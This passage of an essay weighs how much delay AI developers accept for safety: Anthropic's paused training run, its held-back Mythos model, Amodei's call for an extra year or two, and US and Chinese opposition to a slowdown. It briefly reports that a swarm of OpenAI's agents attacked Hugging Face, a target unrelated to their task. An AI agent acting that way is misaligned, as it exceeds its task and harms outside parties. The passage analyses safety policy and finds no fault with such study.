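These equivalents overstate the overhead that the developers accepted. An overhead factor of 1.2 applies to every model a company trains, whereas Anthropic delayed one training run while continuing its research. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. By that measure, Anthropic's delay was equivalent to a c of about 1.01. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four.

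Outsiders can't confirm even the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The newsletter's author does believe the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests investors didn't mind the delay. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares at the day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost.

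An earlier decision may be a better sign of tolerance. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Four months is within Christiano's range for subtle risks. However, a company can still use a model internally while delaying its release, so this delay, too, may have set Anthropic back by less than its full length.

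These companies paused to fix security and improve training, without knowing how much safer the result would be. They might give up much more for a method that was certain to align their models, or they might refuse a permanent overhead smaller than a single pause. The pauses are evidence that leading developers will sometimes give up weeks without a law forcing them to, but they are very weak evidence about whether anyone would accept c = 2 on every model for years.

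In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. That would be an overhead factor of 5 to 25, the same as Christiano's forecast for his median bad case. Amodei's two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. The attack fits Christiano's expectation that visible failures would lead companies to slow down, although it was not an attempted coup and the slowdown so far is much shorter than the one Amodei wants.

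He also makes the year or two conditional. He argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do this work without giving up their commercial advantage or the American lead. Anthropic had already said in June that a pause would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the temporary slowdowns but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

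Any binding agreement would need government support, and in September the two governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, were hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. As long as both governments remain opposed, each developer has to decide alone how much of its lead to give up.
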